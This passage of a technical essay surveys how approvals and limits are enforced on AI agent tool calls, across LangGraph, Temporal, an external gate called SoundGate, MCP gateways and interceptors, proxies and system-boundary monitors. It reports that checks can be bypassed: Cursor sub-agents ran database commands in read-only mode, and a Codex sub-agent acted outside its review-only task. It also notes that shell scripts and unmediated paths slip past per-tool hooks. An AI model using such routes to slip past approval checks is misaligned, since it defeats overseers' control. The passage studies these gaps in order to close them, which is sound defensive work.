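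LangGraph's maintainers come closest to addressing this in their issue tracker. One of them filed an issue about a node with two pending interrupts, which runs again after only one is answered. The issue remains open as an enhancement. The project has merged a partial fix for single interrupts, and in January 2026 it closed three bugs in how parallel interrupts receive their answers. These concern matching answers to questions and don't commit the project to holding siblings back.

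Khan himself filed another report, about "sync" mode, which LangChain lists as the most durable checkpoint setting. He found that LangGraph hands a finished task's result and the next checkpoint to the same thread pool without enforcing their order. After a crash at that point, one machine repeated the task's effect and another did not. Several developers reproduced the duplicate effect, and three pull requests propose enforcing the order.

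### The same tests on Temporal

An obvious response is to move the agent to a durable-execution engine, so Khan ran the four tests on Temporal (server 1.31.2), with automatic retries switched off. When he shut down the worker during an approval wait and forced a new one to replay the whole history, the earlier effect happened only once.

The other three tests came out much as they had in the agent frameworks, so moving to Temporal would fix only one of the four problems. When an approval wait and an Activity ran side by side, the Activity's effect occurred before the decision. A blocking Activity carried on after cancellation unless it sent heartbeats, the periodic signals it uses to report progress and learn of a cancellation. An Activity that overran its deadline also completed its effect. Khan does not count these results as broken guarantees, because Temporal's documentation describes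 cancellation as cooperative and does not suggest that waiting in one branch pauses another.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework can't easily hold back a sibling branch's effects while another branch awaits approval. Khan assumes that branches of one step run concurrently, that an approval suspends only its own branch, and that no answer can arrive until the step returns control to the caller. If nothing delays the sibling's effect until the decision, the effect happens during the pause. If the step's own schedule delays it, branches with effects no longer run in parallel. The remaining option is a separate component that each effect must pass through before it happens. That component could be inside the framework, but Khan puts it outside so that one gate can serve several frameworks.

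His gate, SoundGate, is a small separate process. A wrapper around each tool submits three things: the run, a key that identifies the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. The decision is short:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is cancelled:               refuse
    if (run, key) is already released: refuse as a duplicate
    if (run, key) was rejected:        refuse
    if needs_approval:                 hold until someone decides
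    otherwise:                         record (run, key) and release
```

The wrapper contacts the payment provider only after the gate releases the call. A worker thread that wakes up after a cancellation is therefore refused if it hasn't yet passed the gate. Unlike a `Command`, which carries no proof of who approved, each SoundGate decision must include a code computed with a secret key, and SoundGate ignores forged decisions.

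With the gate, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause. The comparison slightly favours the gate, because the test marked the consequential effect as needing approval, whereas the version without the gate left it on an unguarded branch. SoundGate doesn't record that a run is paused, so if the refund needs approval and the e-mail doesn't, the rules above release the e-mail at once. The gate's distinctive gains are on replay, cancellation and timeouts, where a developer can't get the same result just by moving an approval.

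In LangGraph, a node that issues a refund and then pauses will submit the refund again on resume. SoundGate refuses the second request as a duplicate, so the customer gets the 40 dollars only once. But the wrapper returns "not performed" instead of the original receipt, so the node may continue as if the refund had failed. A LangGraph task would return the saved receipt. SoundGate also records the release before the payment happens, so if a crash occurs between the two, it refuses the next attempt as a duplicate and the customer gets nothing.

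The choice of key also matters. If the key is just `refund:A17`, it blocks a second, legitimate refund on the same order in the same run. Keys apply only within a single run, so if double-clicking a button starts two runs, both would pay the refund.

SoundGate's measured delay is small. A decision takes about 53 microseconds over a local connection. In 20 τ-bench episodes with every write approved immediately, SoundGate released all 20 writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while the episodes lasted about 37 seconds. If the gate saves each decision to disk before answering, which it must do to survive a crash, the median rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. The Python wrapper is 22 lines long, but finding every tool that needs it in a real codebase takes more work.

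Khan checked a model of the gate's logic with proof tools and an exhaustive search of about 75 million states. Testing also exposed a bug that could have released a held effect twice. These checks cover the gate's decisions and assume that every effect goes through the gate. If a developer forgets one wrapper, the tool can bypass the gate unless the operating system blocks its other routes. Wrappers must refuse calls when the gate is down, so an outage stops all refunds. The gate also can't recall a payment it has already released.

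### Whether a language-level handler would do better

An effect handler starts with the same problem as `interrupt`. When a branch performs `refund`, the handler receives only that branch's resumption, so the e-mail branch keeps running if it is on another thread.

The situation changes when the handler is also the scheduler, as in Bauer and Pretnar's example with a queue of threads. Every branch is then a resumption that the handler runs when it chooses, and each effect arrives as an operation. Such a handler could let lookups continue and hold everything else:

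```
handle run_both(refund_branch, email_branch) with:
    lookup_order(order_id), rest ->
        order = perform lookup_order(order_id)
        resume rest with order
    refund(order_id, amount), rest ->
        add this request and rest to held
        run the next branch
    send_email(address, text), rest ->
        add this request and rest to held
        run the next branch
```

Once each branch has finished or is in `held`, the handler asks the supervisor. If she approves, it pays the refund, sends the e-mail and resumes both branches. If she rejects, it can resume both branches with a refusal, so the customer never reads the false announcement. Unlike LangGraph's supersteps, this lets an unrelated branch make ten more lookups while these two wait.

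The clause for `send_email` has to hold the message even when no refund is waiting yet. If it sent e-mails immediately, the outcome would depend on which branch the scheduler ran first. Even a harmless e-mail therefore waits for the slowest branch. LangChain's batched mode gets the same information without this wait, because the model's reply lists all the calls before any of them starts.

The difficulty returns when branches run on several processor cores. Each thread would need the handler installed around it, and these copies of the handler would need to share a list of held requests, with a lock to prevent two threads from changing it at once. The shared list serves the same purpose as SoundGate, which also processes its decisions one at a time. Language support could still help with Khan's condition, since an effect row can reveal a branch that requests a refund outside the handler,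 at least if the payment system is reachable only through that operation.

A handler can cancel the remaining branches by never running their resumptions, so they make no further requests. Resuming each one with an error may be better, because its clean-up code then runs. Either way, the handler gets control only when a branch performs an operation, much as asyncio gets control only at an `await`, so a branch in a long calculation continues until its next request. If the handler's own clause makes a blocking call to the payment provider, the entire scheduler waits and can't detect a missed deadline until the call returns, as in CrewAI.

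A handler that sends the payment request without blocking can store the resumption and act on the deadline in time, but it still can't determine whether the provider has paid. In the first version of the example, `refund` could return only a receipt or a refusal, and neither is true after a timeout. The operation needs a third possible result, "outcome unknown", and `settle` needs a branch that checks with the provider before it pays again or writes to the customer.

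## Proxies and gateways in front of Model Context Protocol servers

Each call to a tool on an MCP server already leaves the agent framework as a message, so an operator can intercept it with a proxy instead of wrapping every tool as Khan's gate requires. MCP uses JSON-RPC, a format in which each reply repeats the identifier of its request. The client, the part of the agent application that communicates with servers, first sends `tools/list` to get a list of the tools a server offers. When the model picks one, the client sends `tools/call`.

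### One refund through a gateway

For the 40-dollar refund, the message looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "payments__refund",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "A17", "amount": 40}
  }
}
```

1. The client sends the message to the gateway's address, with a token that identifies the caller.
2. The gateway runs its request check, which can refuse the call or change the amount.
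3. The gateway routes the call. Many gateways combine several servers, so they put a server name in front of each tool name to avoid clashes. Here the gateway splits the name at the first double underscore, looks up `payments` and forwards the call as plain `refund`.
4. The gateway adds the credential that the payment server requires.
5. The server runs the code of `refund` and sends back a receipt with the identifier 7.
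6. The gateway runs its response check, which can redact or replace the receipt.
7. The client receives the reply, and the framework adds it to the conversation.

| The gateway receives | The gateway does not receive |
|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | The customer's messages and the rest of the model's context |
| The caller's identity, if the token carries it | The agent's variables, saved state and other pending calls |
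| The server's result or error | The payments, e-mails and log entries the server makes in between |

A gateway can enforce a 100-dollar limit on refunds, but it can't judge whether a customer deserves one, because the complaint is in the conversation, which the gateway doesn't see.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions and the opening handshake, so every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). To keep state between calls, a server issues a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Because each message stands alone, any copy of a gateway can process it, which makes it easier to run many copies. But a gateway that kept a refund budget under the old session identifier needs another key, such as the caller's identity.

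A gateway is a good place to enforce that budget. Each attempt by a retry wrapper in the agent reaches the gateway as a separate message, so the gateway's check runs inside the retry, as the earlier example required. The gateway also checks the arguments after the agent's own hooks have edited them. If a Claude Code hook raises a 90-dollar refund to 110 dollars to cover shipping, the gateway applies its limit to the 110 dollars.

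Adding a gateway can also disable a check inside the agent. The Claude Code hook for the payment server matches `mcp__payments__.*`. If the team moved that server behind a gateway called `tools`, the refund tool would become `mcp__tools__payments__refund`, and the hook would no longer match it.

### Amazon's request and response interceptors

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway is a hosted gateway for agent tools. Its interceptors, which AWS released in November 2025 according to Kano, in *I filtered the list of tool information available in the Response Interceptor*, are Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. One runs before the gateway calls the server, and the other runs before the gateway answers the client. This request interceptor enforces the refund limit:

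```python
def refund_limit(event, context):
    body = event["mcp"]["gatewayRequest"]["body"]
    params = body.get("params", {})
    if params.get("name") == "refund" and params["arguments"]["amount"] > 100:
        refusal = {"isError": True, "content": [
            {"type": "text", "text": "refused: over the limit"}]}
        output = {"transformedGatewayResponse": {
            "statusCode": 200,
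            "body": {"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": body["id"], "result": refusal}}}
    else:
        output = {"transformedGatewayRequest": {"body": body}}
    return {"interceptorOutputVersion": "1.0", "mcp": output}
```

According to AWS's *Types of interceptors*, the gateway returns a `transformedGatewayResponse` to the client immediately, even if the interceptor function also supplies a changed request. That field can hold a saved order or an invented receipt. The function receives the request's headers, including the caller's token, only if the operator enables this.

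A response interceptor receives the original request along with the reply, so it could check that the receipt shows the amount the agent requested. For MCP servers, it also runs when the request interceptor has answered in the server's place. An audit log kept in the response interceptor therefore includes refusals, but a budget counter kept there must check that the refund went through before adding the amount. For plain HTTP services behind the same gateway, the response interceptor doesn't run in that case, so the audit log would miss the refusals.

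Streaming can also make a counter record the same payment twice. When it is on, a server can send several messages in reply to one call, and the response interceptor runs once for each message that has an identifier. Suppose the payment server first sends the user the prompt "Confirm this action?" and then sends the receipt. The interceptor runs twice, with the original 40-dollar request attached both times, so a counter that adds 40 on every run would record 80 dollars. The interceptor can change the status code and headers only on its first run, because the gateway has already sent them by the second.

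When streaming, the AWS gateway forwards three kinds of message directly to the client, bypassing the response interceptor: progress updates, log messages and keep-alive pings. If the payment server puts a card number in a log message, an interceptor that redacts card numbers never receives it. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists the deprecation of logging as final, but servers on older versions of the protocol can still send log messages.

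Size can also limit redaction. A Lambda call can carry at most 6 MB, counting request and response together, and large replies from HTTP services can exceed this. AWS's remedy is to omit the reply's body from the interceptor's input. The interceptor can still check the status and headers, but unless it returns a new body, the gateway sends the original to the client unredacted.

AWS's description of the interceptor types doesn't specify what happens to a call when the Lambda function crashes or times out. A team that relies on the refund limit should break the function on purpose and check whether the refund still goes through.

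### Docker's before, after and around

Docker's open-source gateway runs MCP servers as well as relaying their messages. When a refund call arrives, the gateway finds the server that offers the tool and starts it in a container if it isn't already running. It then adds the credentials, applies security restrictions and forwards the call, as Docker's *MCP Gateway* describes. The container limits the server's privileges, network access and use of the machine, which gives an operator some control over what happens between the request and the receipt. If the refund tool should contact only the payment provider, a network restriction could stop it from sending data elsewhere, but the gateway still wouldn't receive each of the server's internal effects as a request.

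An operator adds interceptors when starting the gateway:

```bash
docker mcp gateway run \
  --interceptor=before:exec:/opt/checks/refund-limit \
  --interceptor=after:docker:redact-cards \
  --interceptor=around:http:localhost:8080/audit
```

The first word sets the check's position, and the second sets whether it runs as a local program, a container or a web service. The example in Docker's *Interceptors (beta)* is a script that runs after the tool finishes and before the client receives the response. Like a `PostToolUse` hook, it runs too late to prevent the payment.

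"Around" normally means a wrapper that calls the tool itself, as in AspectJ. According to the reference page on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go software, the `ToMiddleware` method turns each interceptor into a wrapper inside the gateway. But an outside script or web service can't receive a Go function to call. It can only exchange data with the wrapper, so it presumably can't repeat the tool call unless the wrapper offers a way to request that. The reference page gives the syntax for "around" but doesn't define how a script or service interacts with the wrapper.

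Docker also lists checks built into the gateway. One verifies a server's container image before use, one logs calls, and one scans messages in both directions for passwords and similar secrets. Another turns an "unauthorised" error from GitHub's MCP server into a link where the user can grant access.

### Guardrails that run as workflows

Dapr, an open-source runtime for distributed applications, includes a durable-execution engine. Diagrid's managed Dapr platform, Catalyst, uses this engine to run checks on MCP tool calls. Each tool call becomes a workflow, and each check runs as a workflow inside it, so the platform records every step and can resume after a crash.

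Diagrid's *MCP guardrails* defines four places for a check: before and after listing the tools, and before and after calling one. Its example refuses refunds above 1,000 dollars by raising an exception before the call. The model receives the exception's message as a tool error and can react to it. If the operator names a check that doesn't exist, the call also stops with an error.

An exception after the call makes the whole workflow fail, and the error goes to the calling program instead of the model. Suppose the server pays the 40-dollar refund and then the audit check crashes because its database is full. The program gets an error even though the refund went through, and if it tries again, the customer may get 80 dollars. Diagrid therefore advises developers to write audit checks that never raise an exception.

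Checks run in a fixed order, and by default Catalyst ignores what they return. A check can change the data only if it has the setting `mutate: true`. If a developer forgets this setting on a redaction check, the check runs without an error, but the customer's e-mail address still reaches the payment server.

Several agents can share one central policy application, and a change there applies to all of them without redeploying any. But ordinary MCP clients and frameworks such as LangGraph can't use these checks, because the application must call its tools through Dapr's workflow software. Every tool call also writes to the workflow database. Diagrid recommends simpler access policies for most teams and advises against using these checks for steps that wait a long time for a person.

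### A common format for interceptors

A refund limit written for AgentCore won't run in Docker's gateway or in Catalyst, because each has its own message format. The *Interceptors Charter* of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) working group, led mostly by Bloomberg engineers, calls this an M × N problem, because each of M applications needs a separate integration with each of N checks. The group wants to add interceptors to MCP that programs can discover and call, like tools.

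*Interceptors for MCP* (Degiorgio and Chan, 2026) proposes two types of interceptor. A validator takes a message and returns a decision, while a mutator takes a message and returns a changed one. Together they do two of the jobs of a verdict hook. A mutator on a request returns another request, so as described it couldn't answer in the server's place with a saved order, which an AgentCore interceptor can do.

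Validators run in parallel, and mutators run one after another. When a program sends data, it runs the mutators first so that the validators check what it actually sends. When it receives data, it runs the validators first so that the mutators process only checked data.

This rule matters for the 90-dollar refund with 20 dollars of shipping and a limit of 100:

| Where the interceptors run | Order for the request | Amount the limit checks | Outcome |
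|---|---|---|---|
| With the client, before sending | Add shipping, then check | 110 | Refused |
| With the server, after receiving | Check, then add shipping | 90 | Pays 110 |

The same two interceptors block the refund on one side and allow a refund of 110 dollars on the other. The pkg.go.dev page for the group's Go implementation confirms the order in which interceptors run on the server side. The tool's own code should therefore also enforce the limit, or the shipping should be added on the client's side.

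Mutators run in order of priority number, lowest first. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026), a blog post from an authentication company, explains why requests and responses can have separate numbers: redaction has to run before compression on the way out and after decompression on the way in. In the version that WorkOS describes, mutators with equal numbers run in alphabetical order by name. Suppose `add-shipping` adds 20 dollars to a refund and `cap-refund` lowers anything above 100 to 100. With equal priorities, a 90-dollar refund becomes 110 and then 100. If someone renames `add-shipping` to `shipping`, the cap runs first and the agent pays 110.

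In audit mode, an interceptor records what it would have done but leaves the message unchanged. A validator records that it would have refused a 400-dollar refund, and a mutator records the change it would have made. An operator could test a new refund limit this way for a week before enforcing it. Each interceptor also has a `failOpen` setting, which the revised text on GitHub requires to be off by default, so a broken check stops the call. When a Claude Code hook breaks, the call usually goes ahead.

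The charter allows three kinds of deployment. An interceptor can run inside the client or server process, like the example validator in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026), which blocks calls to a dangerous tool. That avoids a network delay, but a fault in the check can crash the program it protects. An interceptor can also run as a sidecar, a separate process that sits beside one server and receives all of that server's traffic. Or it can be a remote service that a whole company shares, though each check then requires a network round trip.

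A remote interceptor can sit outside the message's path. The client can send the refund request to the interceptor with the `interceptor/invoke` method, read the decision and then contact the server itself. Enforcement depends on the client asking for a decision and obeying it, as with a verdict hook, whereas a sidecar can withhold the message.

The group also discusses whether to block a tool when the agent calls it or remove it from the `tools/list` reply. WorkOS reports that some contributors prefer removal, because a malicious instruction can't get a model to call a tool it has never been shown. Others prefer a check at call time, which can take the arguments into account and is the only one of the two that can limit the amount of a refund. Removing `refund` from the list resembles giving the agent a smaller effect row, but the list isn't enforced by itself, so the gateway must also refuse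 calls to tools it has hidden.

### Whether SEP-1763 is still a draft

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The interceptor proposal began in November 2025 as GitHub issue 1763, and most people still call it SEP-1763. Sources disagree about its status. WorkOS described it in July 2026 as a draft in an open issue, and the working group's charter also lists it as a draft. But MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design record from a project that builds an MCP sidecar, reports that the issue closed on 22 April 2026, one day after the group adopted its charter. Pull request 2624 replaced the issue and refined the proposal's text.

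The numbering rules explain part of the confusion. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal takes its number from its pull request, so the current text would be SEP-2624. "Superseded" is also a formal status for a finished proposal that a newer one replaces. The interceptor proposal never reached that stage, but its old text is obsolete. WorkOS's post describes that old text, which includes a third type of interceptor for logging. The new text replaces this type with audit mode.

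MCP Hangar recorded the pull request as still open in May. The official index has entries up to October 2026 but lists no interceptor proposal as accepted or final. The replacement is most likely still a draft, so a team that adopts it now should expect changes. The charter lists implementations in Go and C# as in progress and a common sidecar program as an idea.

### Seven kinds of proxy

Programs called "gateways" have quite different powers. Madhava Gaikwad's *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (2026) sorts them into seven modes. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Gaikwad submitted it as an individual in August 2026, so it has no official standing, and it expires in February 2027.

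| Mode | What the proxy does | Example in Gaikwad's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Carries messages unchanged between two kinds of connection | Supergateway |
| Forward | Gives the client one address for several servers | FastMCP proxy |
| Reverse | Stands in for the server, so clients treat it as the server | Microsoft mcp-gateway |
| Transparent | Receives traffic that the network diverts to it | None |
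| Sidecar | Runs beside one server and receives all its traffic | None |
| Federation | Joins several proxies into a hierarchy | MetaMCP, in part |
| Conversion | Presents an ordinary web service as MCP tools | Kong ai-mcp-proxy |

Gaikwad surveyed twelve such programs in early 2026 and found that none could replace another without changes to the client's or server's configuration. They differed in how they handled name clashes, sessions, credentials and failures. None covered more than two modes. The sample isn't representative, because Gaikwad chose programs that were public and documented. The empty sidecar row may be out of date, since MCP Hangar describes its sidecar as already in production.

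A proxy's mode determines which refund checks are possible. A relay doesn't inspect messages, so it can't enforce any. Some transparent proxies read only the HTTP headers, to save time. Model Context Protocol's proposal for standard headers would copy key fields of each message into the headers, including the method and its target, so such a proxy could block the refund tool. It couldn't tell a 40-dollar refund from a 40,000-dollar one, because the amount is in the body. On an encrypted connection, a transparent proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read even the headers, and the client has to trust the proxy's certificate.

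An MCP client often starts a local server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, which MCP calls stdio. As Gaikwad points out, a transparent proxy then has no network path to intercept. The operator has to change the client's configuration so that it contacts a proxy, which starts the server. Docker's gateway works this way.

Gaikwad's draft also sets rules for failures. A proxy must not retry a call that may have side effects unless the tool's description marks it as idempotent, which would rule out automatic retries of most refunds. The proxy may hold messages while a server restarts and deliver them afterwards. If the client gives up after 30 seconds and the proxy delivers the refund request after 45, the customer gets a refund that the agent has reported as failed. The draft requires a time limit on held messages, and operators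 should set it shorter than the client's timeout.

### Compared with an effect handler

In the notation used for middleware and verdict hooks, the two AgentCore interceptors look like this:

$$\text{request interceptor}:\quad \alpha \;\to\; \alpha + \beta$$

$$\text{response interceptor}:\quad \alpha \times \beta \;\to\; \beta$$

The sum $\alpha + \beta$ means that the function returns either a request to forward or an answer to send back. An effect-handler clause also receives the resumption, of type $\beta \to \rho$. A gateway has nothing of that type because the rest of the run is in the client's process. The gateway has only an open request, which it can answer once.

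The gateway can delay that answer only as long as the client keeps waiting. If a supervisor takes the weekend to decide on the refund, the connection will usually close first. MCP has an extension called Tasks for long-running work, so a gateway could in principle accept the refund as a task and finish it on Monday, if the client supports the extension and still exists by then. Something else, such as LangGraph, has to save the conversation.

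A gateway also can't solve the problems of replay and sibling calls without help from the agent. When LangGraph reruns a node, the second refund arrives as a new message with a new identifier, and it looks the same as a legitimate second refund on that order. The refund and the e-mail announcing it may arrive as two messages with nothing to connect them. MCP has a convention for passing tracing identifiers with requests, and if the agent supplies them, a gateway could use them to group the calls of one run. It would also need an idempotency key to recognise a repeated refund.

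Effect handlers have the disadvantage of covering only code in one language that performs its effects as operations. A gateway covers any client that sends MCP messages, so a Python agent, a TypeScript agent and a sub-agent started in automatic mode all get the same refund limit if they use the same gateway, without anyone adding a wrapper to each one.

A gateway can also hold credentials that the agent lacks. Gaikwad recommends this arrangement, in which the gateway adds the payment server's credential in step 4. Without that credential, the agent can't make an authorised call to the payment server by itself, although it may have another tool that can access the same money. Forwarding the client's own token is simpler, but Gaikwad advises against it in most modes because a server could be made to act on a token issued for another purpose.

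A gateway runs outside the agent's process, often on another machine. If a developer deletes the refund limit from the agent's code, the gateway's copy stays in place, and if the agent crashes, the gateway's records survive. An effect handler in the agent's process offers neither protection. However, the gateway is a valuable target for attackers because it may hold the credentials for every server behind it.

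## Effects that pass no interception point

Middleware, hooks and gateways all check named tool calls, but the effects of a call depend on the code behind the name. One call can cause many effects, and two tools with different names can cause the same effect. For example, a gateway can refuse every 400-dollar call to `refund`, but the agent can still pay out 400 dollars if another tool lets it run a program that contacts the payment provider.

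To control refunds, a check needs both coverage and meaning. It has coverage if every refund must pass through it (complete mediation), and meaning if the request it receives contains enough information to recognise a refund and its amount. A hook on `refund` has meaning because it receives "order A17, 40 dollars", but it lacks coverage because refunds can be issued without calling `refund`. A hook on a shell tool may receive every command, but the command `python month_end.py` doesn't include the amount of any refund the script issues.

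### Which actions reach which check

The last column of this table represents a check at the operating system or network boundary. Such a check receives the file operations and connections of whatever runs inside that boundary.

| Action | Framework hook | MCP gateway | System boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool in the agent's process | Yes, if the developer registered it in a way the hook covers | No, because there is no MCP message | Only the resulting file operations and connections |
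| Tool run by the model provider | Not with OpenAI's tool guardrails | No, because the provider runs the tool itself | Only the traffic between agent and provider |
| Program started by a shell or code tool | At most the command, as one call | At most one call, if the shell is itself an MCP tool | Yes, each file operation and connection |
| Tool called from generated code | Each call, if the code's runtime intercepts it; otherwise one call for the whole program | Yes, if the call goes through the gateway | Only the resulting file operations and connections |
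| Sub-agent | Depends on the framework | Yes, if the sub-agent uses the same gateway | Yes, if the sub-agent runs inside the boundary |
| A tool's own network calls | No | No | Yes, if the tool runs inside the boundary |

Tools that the model provider runs are the hardest to intercept. OpenAI's tool guardrails don't apply to them, and a boundary around the agent's machine doesn't extend to the provider's servers. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a monitor that decrypts and logs traffic to the model provider but always lets it through, because the agent can't run without its model. If the provider performs an action during a model call, the monitor can log the exchange but doesn't control whether the action happens.

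*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tool that makes its own network calls. According to its description, `write_file` only writes text to a file, but its code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service. A hook receives only the path and the text, which don't reveal the metrics request. A boundary around the tool would intercept that request. If the tool runs on someone else's server, a boundary around the agent intercepts only the agent's request to that server.

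### One approved command

Suppose the support agent has a shell tool and proposes to run `python month_end.py`. The file contains this loop:

```
for order in orders_due_for_refund():
    result = refund(order.id, 40)
    if result is a receipt:
        send_email(order.customer, "We have refunded 40 dollars.")
```

A supervisor approves the command. Twelve orders are due, so the program pays 480 dollars and sends twelve e-mails. The hook receives only one request, for the shell tool.

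| | Hook on the shell tool | Effect handler around the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it receives | 1 command | 12 refunds, then an e-mail for each one paid |
| Content of a request | The command's text | Order number and amount, or recipient and message |
| Effect of a 100-dollar daily budget | None | Pays 2 refunds and refuses 10 |
| Stopping halfway | Not possible through its verdict | Possible at any refund or e-mail |

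The budget wrapper from the middleware example doesn't help either, since it counts calls to the `refund` tool and the agent made none. If the supervisor read the file before approving it, they would learn that the program pays refunds, but not how many, because that depends on the orders due when it runs. An effect handler would intercept these refunds only if the loop ran inside the handled block and performed them as operations. A shell command usually starts a separate program, which a handler in the agent's own language wouldn't cover.

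According to LangChain's *Approval modes*, the company's local coding agent asks for approval before it edits files, runs shell commands, makes web requests or delegates work, but not before it uses tools that only read files. A program started through the shell tool can edit files and make web requests without calling the agent's tools for those actions, so one approval of the command covers them all. Auto mode replaces some of the user's oversight with what LangChain calls an authorisation heuristic, and LangChain warns that this mode does not provide sandbox containment or an operating-system boundary.

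Research systems that check tool calls can have the same gap. Hempel and colleagues cite FORGE, a policy system that excludes the effects of shell commands from its coverage. Its later extension treats the scripts that agents write for themselves as impossible to model in advance.

### Calls from generated code

Some agents write a short program that calls several tools instead of requesting the tools one at a time. The model then makes a single tool call whose argument is source code. A hook on that call receives the whole program, but it has to analyze the text to determine which tools the program will call, how often and with which arguments.

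The runtime that executes the program can intercept each call. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes this for Code Mode, in which generated code calls tools through objects called connectors. A developer can set `requiresApproval` on a connector method, such as one that creates a GitHub issue. When the code calls that method, the runtime records the method and its arguments and pauses before the tool runs.

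After an approval, the runtime reruns the same source code from the beginning. For calls that have already completed, it returns the results stored in a log. It then runs the approved call and continues. If the month-end loop ran this way with approval required for `refund`, the supervisor would get twelve requests, each with an order number and an amount. The code would run thirteen times, but each refund would happen only once because the log contains every completed connector call, unlike LangGraph's record for `interrupt`.

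This check is one of the closest mechanisms in agent products to an effect handler. It receives a named operation while a program is running and determines whether the program continues. But it applies only to calls through a connector. If the same code could open its own network connection, it could send requests without approval, so the runtime also has to restrict what the code can reach directly.

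### Sub-agents and the parent's rules

When an agent delegates work, a hook in the parent session may receive only the delegation. Tan and colleagues cite a report that a child session in Goose ran without its parent's approval rule. The report concerns one revision of the software, and a maintainer acknowledged it. According to Goose's *Subagents* documentation, however, Goose disables sub-agents in both of its approval modes, so the child should not have started. The report and the documentation may describe different versions, or Goose may not have behaved as documented.

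Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar problem. Its Ask mode is supposed to be read-only. However, the forum thread *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode* describes a sub-agent that used a shell to connect to a MySQL database and run requests. The reply confirms that the restriction should also apply to sub-agents and mentions similar reports.

A task description limits a sub-agent even less than a mode does. Tan and colleagues cite another report in which a sub-agent of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was assigned to review code without changing it. It generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the repository. The repository stayed unchanged, so checking it alone would have found nothing wrong.

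An effect handler around the parent would also receive the child's requests, provided the child runs inside the handled block. Even if the child has a more lenient handler, that handler can move money only by performing `refund` again, and this second request goes outward to the parent's handler. The child can therefore add restrictions but can't remove the parent's, as long as `refund` is the only way to reach the payment system. If the parent starts the child as a separate process, the handler doesn't cover it, and the rule has to be passed to the child some other way.

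One way is to attach it to the child's authority. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each request carry the whole chain of delegation, and that an agent may do only what everyone in the chain may do:

$$A_{\text{effective}} \;=\; A_{\text{user}} \,\cap\, A_{\text{parent}} \,\cap\, A_{\text{child}}$$

Each $A$ is a set of permitted actions, excluding any whose permission has expired. If the user's permissions allow refunds of up to 500 dollars, the parent's up to 100 and the child's any amount, the child can refund only up to 100 dollars. In the Goose case, a child in automatic mode would still have needed the approval that its parent needed. Tallam argues for this property from the design's structure but doesn't prove it formally. The reference implementation's tests cover only the core of the policy engine,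 not live agents.

Some products already pass sub-agents' approval requests up to the user. Cubeo sells software for building teams of agents, and in its *Subagent approvals*, a sub-agent's request appears in the user's main chat, however deep the nesting. Cubeo advises developers to require approval for the destructive tool rather than for the delegation, since users would otherwise have to approve every delegation. A tool approval request also gives the user more information, because it contains the actual arguments.

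External sub-agents are harder to cover. In a sample setup from Goose's documentation, Goose starts Codex as an MCP server and delegates tasks to it, with Codex set never to ask for approval. A gateway between them would receive one `tools/call` even if Codex then ran dozens of commands. The sample also confines Codex's writes to the workspace. That restriction doesn't depend on Goose receiving each command, but it allows harmful changes in the workspace as well as useful ones.

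### Counting the paths in Governed MCP

Coverage can be counted, though vendors often describe it in general terms. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) places the check on tool calls in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. Son puts it there because a check in the agent's own process has the same privileges as the agent, so nothing separates the two. Son's system, Anima OS, runs agents in a sandbox, where they can affect anything outside only by calling functions on a fixed list.

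An earlier version of the paper claimed 123 paths from agents to the system, all of them mediated. The July 2026 revision withdraws that claim and reports a new count:

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No check needed | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls available to ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
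| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no check either read only descriptive data or reach no protected resource. The six ungated paths do reach resources. Judging by their names, they store data, fetch it and exchange messages. Son plans to add checks to them at a later milestone.

Therefore, 73% of all paths are mediated, as are 88% of the 49 that reach something worth protecting. These percentages count every path equally, so they don't measure risk. A single ungated route to the network could matter more than several gated tools. The list of paths is more useful because an operator can compare the six ungated ones with what a particular agent needs.

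Son measured his own system during a single boot and counted only synchronous calls. The test submitted a trial call to the check for each of the 20 MCP tools, without running the tools. The argument that there are no other exits depends on the structure of the code and assumes that the sandbox works correctly.

Even when a call passes through an interception point, the check there can misjudge it. In a separate test on 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, the check blocked 30 of 37 dangerous calls and nine of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model that classifies each call, the remaining rules blocked only ten of the 37 dangerous calls.

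### Moving the check to the system boundary

KAIROS, by Hempel and colleagues, monitors an agent without relying on its tools. It runs the unmodified agent in a small virtual machine. The agent's working directory is on the host, and each file operation on it goes through a monitoring process. All network traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts it. The only other channel is the terminal, through which the user sends the task and receives the reply. The monitor therefore receives a file change in the same form whether it comes from a tool, a shell command or a script the agent has just written.

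It represents each action as an event:

$$e = (\textit{channel},\ \textit{direction},\ \textit{operation},\ \textit{object},\ \textit{content})$$

When the month-end program runs inside the virtual machine, each of the twelve refunds becomes a separate event. The monitor follows a policy that the operator writes in advance. It refuses an event if an explicit rule forbids it. It releases an event if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a destination, came from a trusted source and its data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers all other events to what Hempel and colleagues call a decision oracle, which can be a person but was a language model in their tests.

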